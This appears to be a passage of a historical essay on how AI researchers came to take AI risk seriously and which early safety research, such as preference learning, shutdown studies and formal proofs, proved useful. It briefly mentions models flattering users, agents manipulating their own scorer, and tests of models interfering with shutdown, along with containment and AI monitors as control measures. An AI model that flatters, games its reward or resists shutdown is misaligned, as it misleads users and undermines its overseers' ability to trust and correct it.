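Selman thought the main reason for the change was that machines had finally begun to see and hear. For decades researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the machine's surroundings. In his view, even Stanley, the car that won the 2005 desert race, drove more or less blind. Once programs could recognise what a camera recorded, engineers could combine them with the older methods, which made decades of earlier work more useful.

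Selman also credited faster computers, more data, and investment by companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale new to the field. The main ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power. He counted this as evidence for Moravec's belief that hardware determines the pace of progress. AI researchers had not predicted it, and many had given up on neural networks.

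Selman still saw large gaps in what computers could understand. A person who reads that a ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" knows at once that "it" means the table, but computers in 2014 could not work this out. Language models now answer such questions easily. Selman also found no consensus on what to do. Biologists in 1975 could contain their experiments, but AI researchers could hardly restrict face recognition or automated driving just because the same technology might guide a weapon.

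His explanation fits the dates better than the alternatives. Better arguments cannot have been the main cause, because Omohundro and Yudkowsky had published the essential ones by 2008, and the panel reviewed earlier writing on the subject without becoming alarmed. Musk's gift, which paid for research by people already willing to do it, did not persuade the first signatories either, since he announced it four days after the letter appeared.

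Hawking, Musk and Gates brought the subject to the public, but many AI researchers resented hearing about their own field from outsiders. The title of Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* shows how easily the discussion became an argument about who was qualified to speak. Russell, himself an AI researcher, was much harder to dismiss. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated his book *Human Compatible* as important partly because it showed that top scientists now thought the subject worth writing about.

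Some of the apparent change also came from researchers voicing views they already held. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists established researchers who took the danger seriously, including McAllester, who had expected a chain of self-improving machines when he sat on the 2009 panel. A respectable open letter made such researchers more visible and made it easier for others to join them.

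Progress in AI was therefore probably the main reason opinion changed when it did, but it doesn't fully explain who became worried. Ng and LeCun understood deep learning as well as anyone, and they remained unconvinced. The new results persuaded researchers that capable machines might arrive within their careers, but whether this worried them depended on what they thought of the older arguments about goals and control.

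### The reversals of 2023 and what followed

The same thing happened on a larger scale after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2008, Hofstadter had expected that the singularity, if it came, would probably take a couple of centuries. In a 2023 interview, he said that recent systems had overturned some of his deepest beliefs and that the prospect of machines overtaking people frightened him.

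Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the danger. He had thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. One of his reasons, similar to Moravec's point about copying, was that thousands of copies of a neural network can each learn something different and then share it, which human brains cannot do. Bengio had expected superhuman AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take five to twenty years. Both men had signed the 2015 letter, so neither had opposed safety research, but they now considered it more urgent.

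Public statements also became bolder. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but none of the leading ones did. In May Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. The Future of Life Institute lists more than 134,000 signatures for that statement. Twenty-five years after most technologists rejected Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research, a version of it had become a popular cause. In July 2026 employees of AI laboratories published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

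Signatures don't measure a profession's opinion, and well-known researchers still disagree. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, still dismisses the fear of extinction. He argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they do not understand the physical world. Brooks expects progress to remain slow, especially in robots. A person can think superintelligence is far off and still want governments to act now. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also doubts that language models will lead to general AI, but he signed the letter of March 2023 and has campaigned for regulation because he thinks unreliable systems are already dangerous.

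### Which early work proved usable

If Ng was right, most safety research from before about 2015 should turn out to have been wasted, because the researchers did not know what kind of machine they were trying to make safe. Much of that work is now old enough for us to judge whether it was useful.

The clearest success concerns machines that learn what people want. Ng himself had contributed to this in 2000, when he and Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches somebody's behaviour and infers the goal behind it. Russell and colleagues recommended the approach in their 2015 programme. Paul Christiano, who signed the open letter as a graduate student, developed a related method with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017. People compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A program learned to predict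 their choices, and the robot then practised whatever that program scored highly. After about 900 comparisons, the robot learned to do a backflip, which is difficult to define in code.

OpenAI later used the same method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The method made models much better at following instructions, but it also trains them to give answers that people approve of, which are not always true or useful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much.

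Russell and colleagues also made an early prediction that very capable systems would try to manipulate their own reward signals, much as the agents in the Hugging Face incident manipulated their scorer. They suggested putting AI systems in "containers", and Selman suggested using separate AI programs to watch over them. Companies now do both. Neither has proved reliable, but they are among the main protections that exist.

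Work on switching machines off has had mixed results. In a 2015 paper, Yudkowsky, Armstrong and two colleagues tried to design a goal that would leave a machine with no reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. They did not find a satisfactory one. Today's language models also have no explicit goal formula that an engineer could edit this way. But the paper helped define what a correctable machine would do, and researchers now test whether models interfere with attempts to shut them down.

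The attempt to prove that advanced AI is safe has been the least useful so far. Engineers have mathematically verified some software, including seL4, the core of an operating system, because they could write down exactly what it was supposed to do. Nobody can describe a helpful answer that exactly. MIRI worked on the even harder problem of how a machine could prove that its improved successor can be trusted. A theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel implies that a formal system cannot simply prove the reliability of another system as powerful as itself. Laboratories have not needed a solution, because they improve their models by training them on data and testing the results.

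Ng's objection therefore holds for the research that depended most on a guess about the machine's design, but it is weaker for research on faults that many kinds of machine could share. He could add that Christiano and his colleagues produced their method only when they had neural networks to try it on, much as Bostrom's sparrows needed an owl to practise on. But Christiano had come to the problem through the earlier theoretical work. He was the lead author of the paper on logic and probability from MIRI's 2012 workshop, although that paper has not been used to build any leading AI system.
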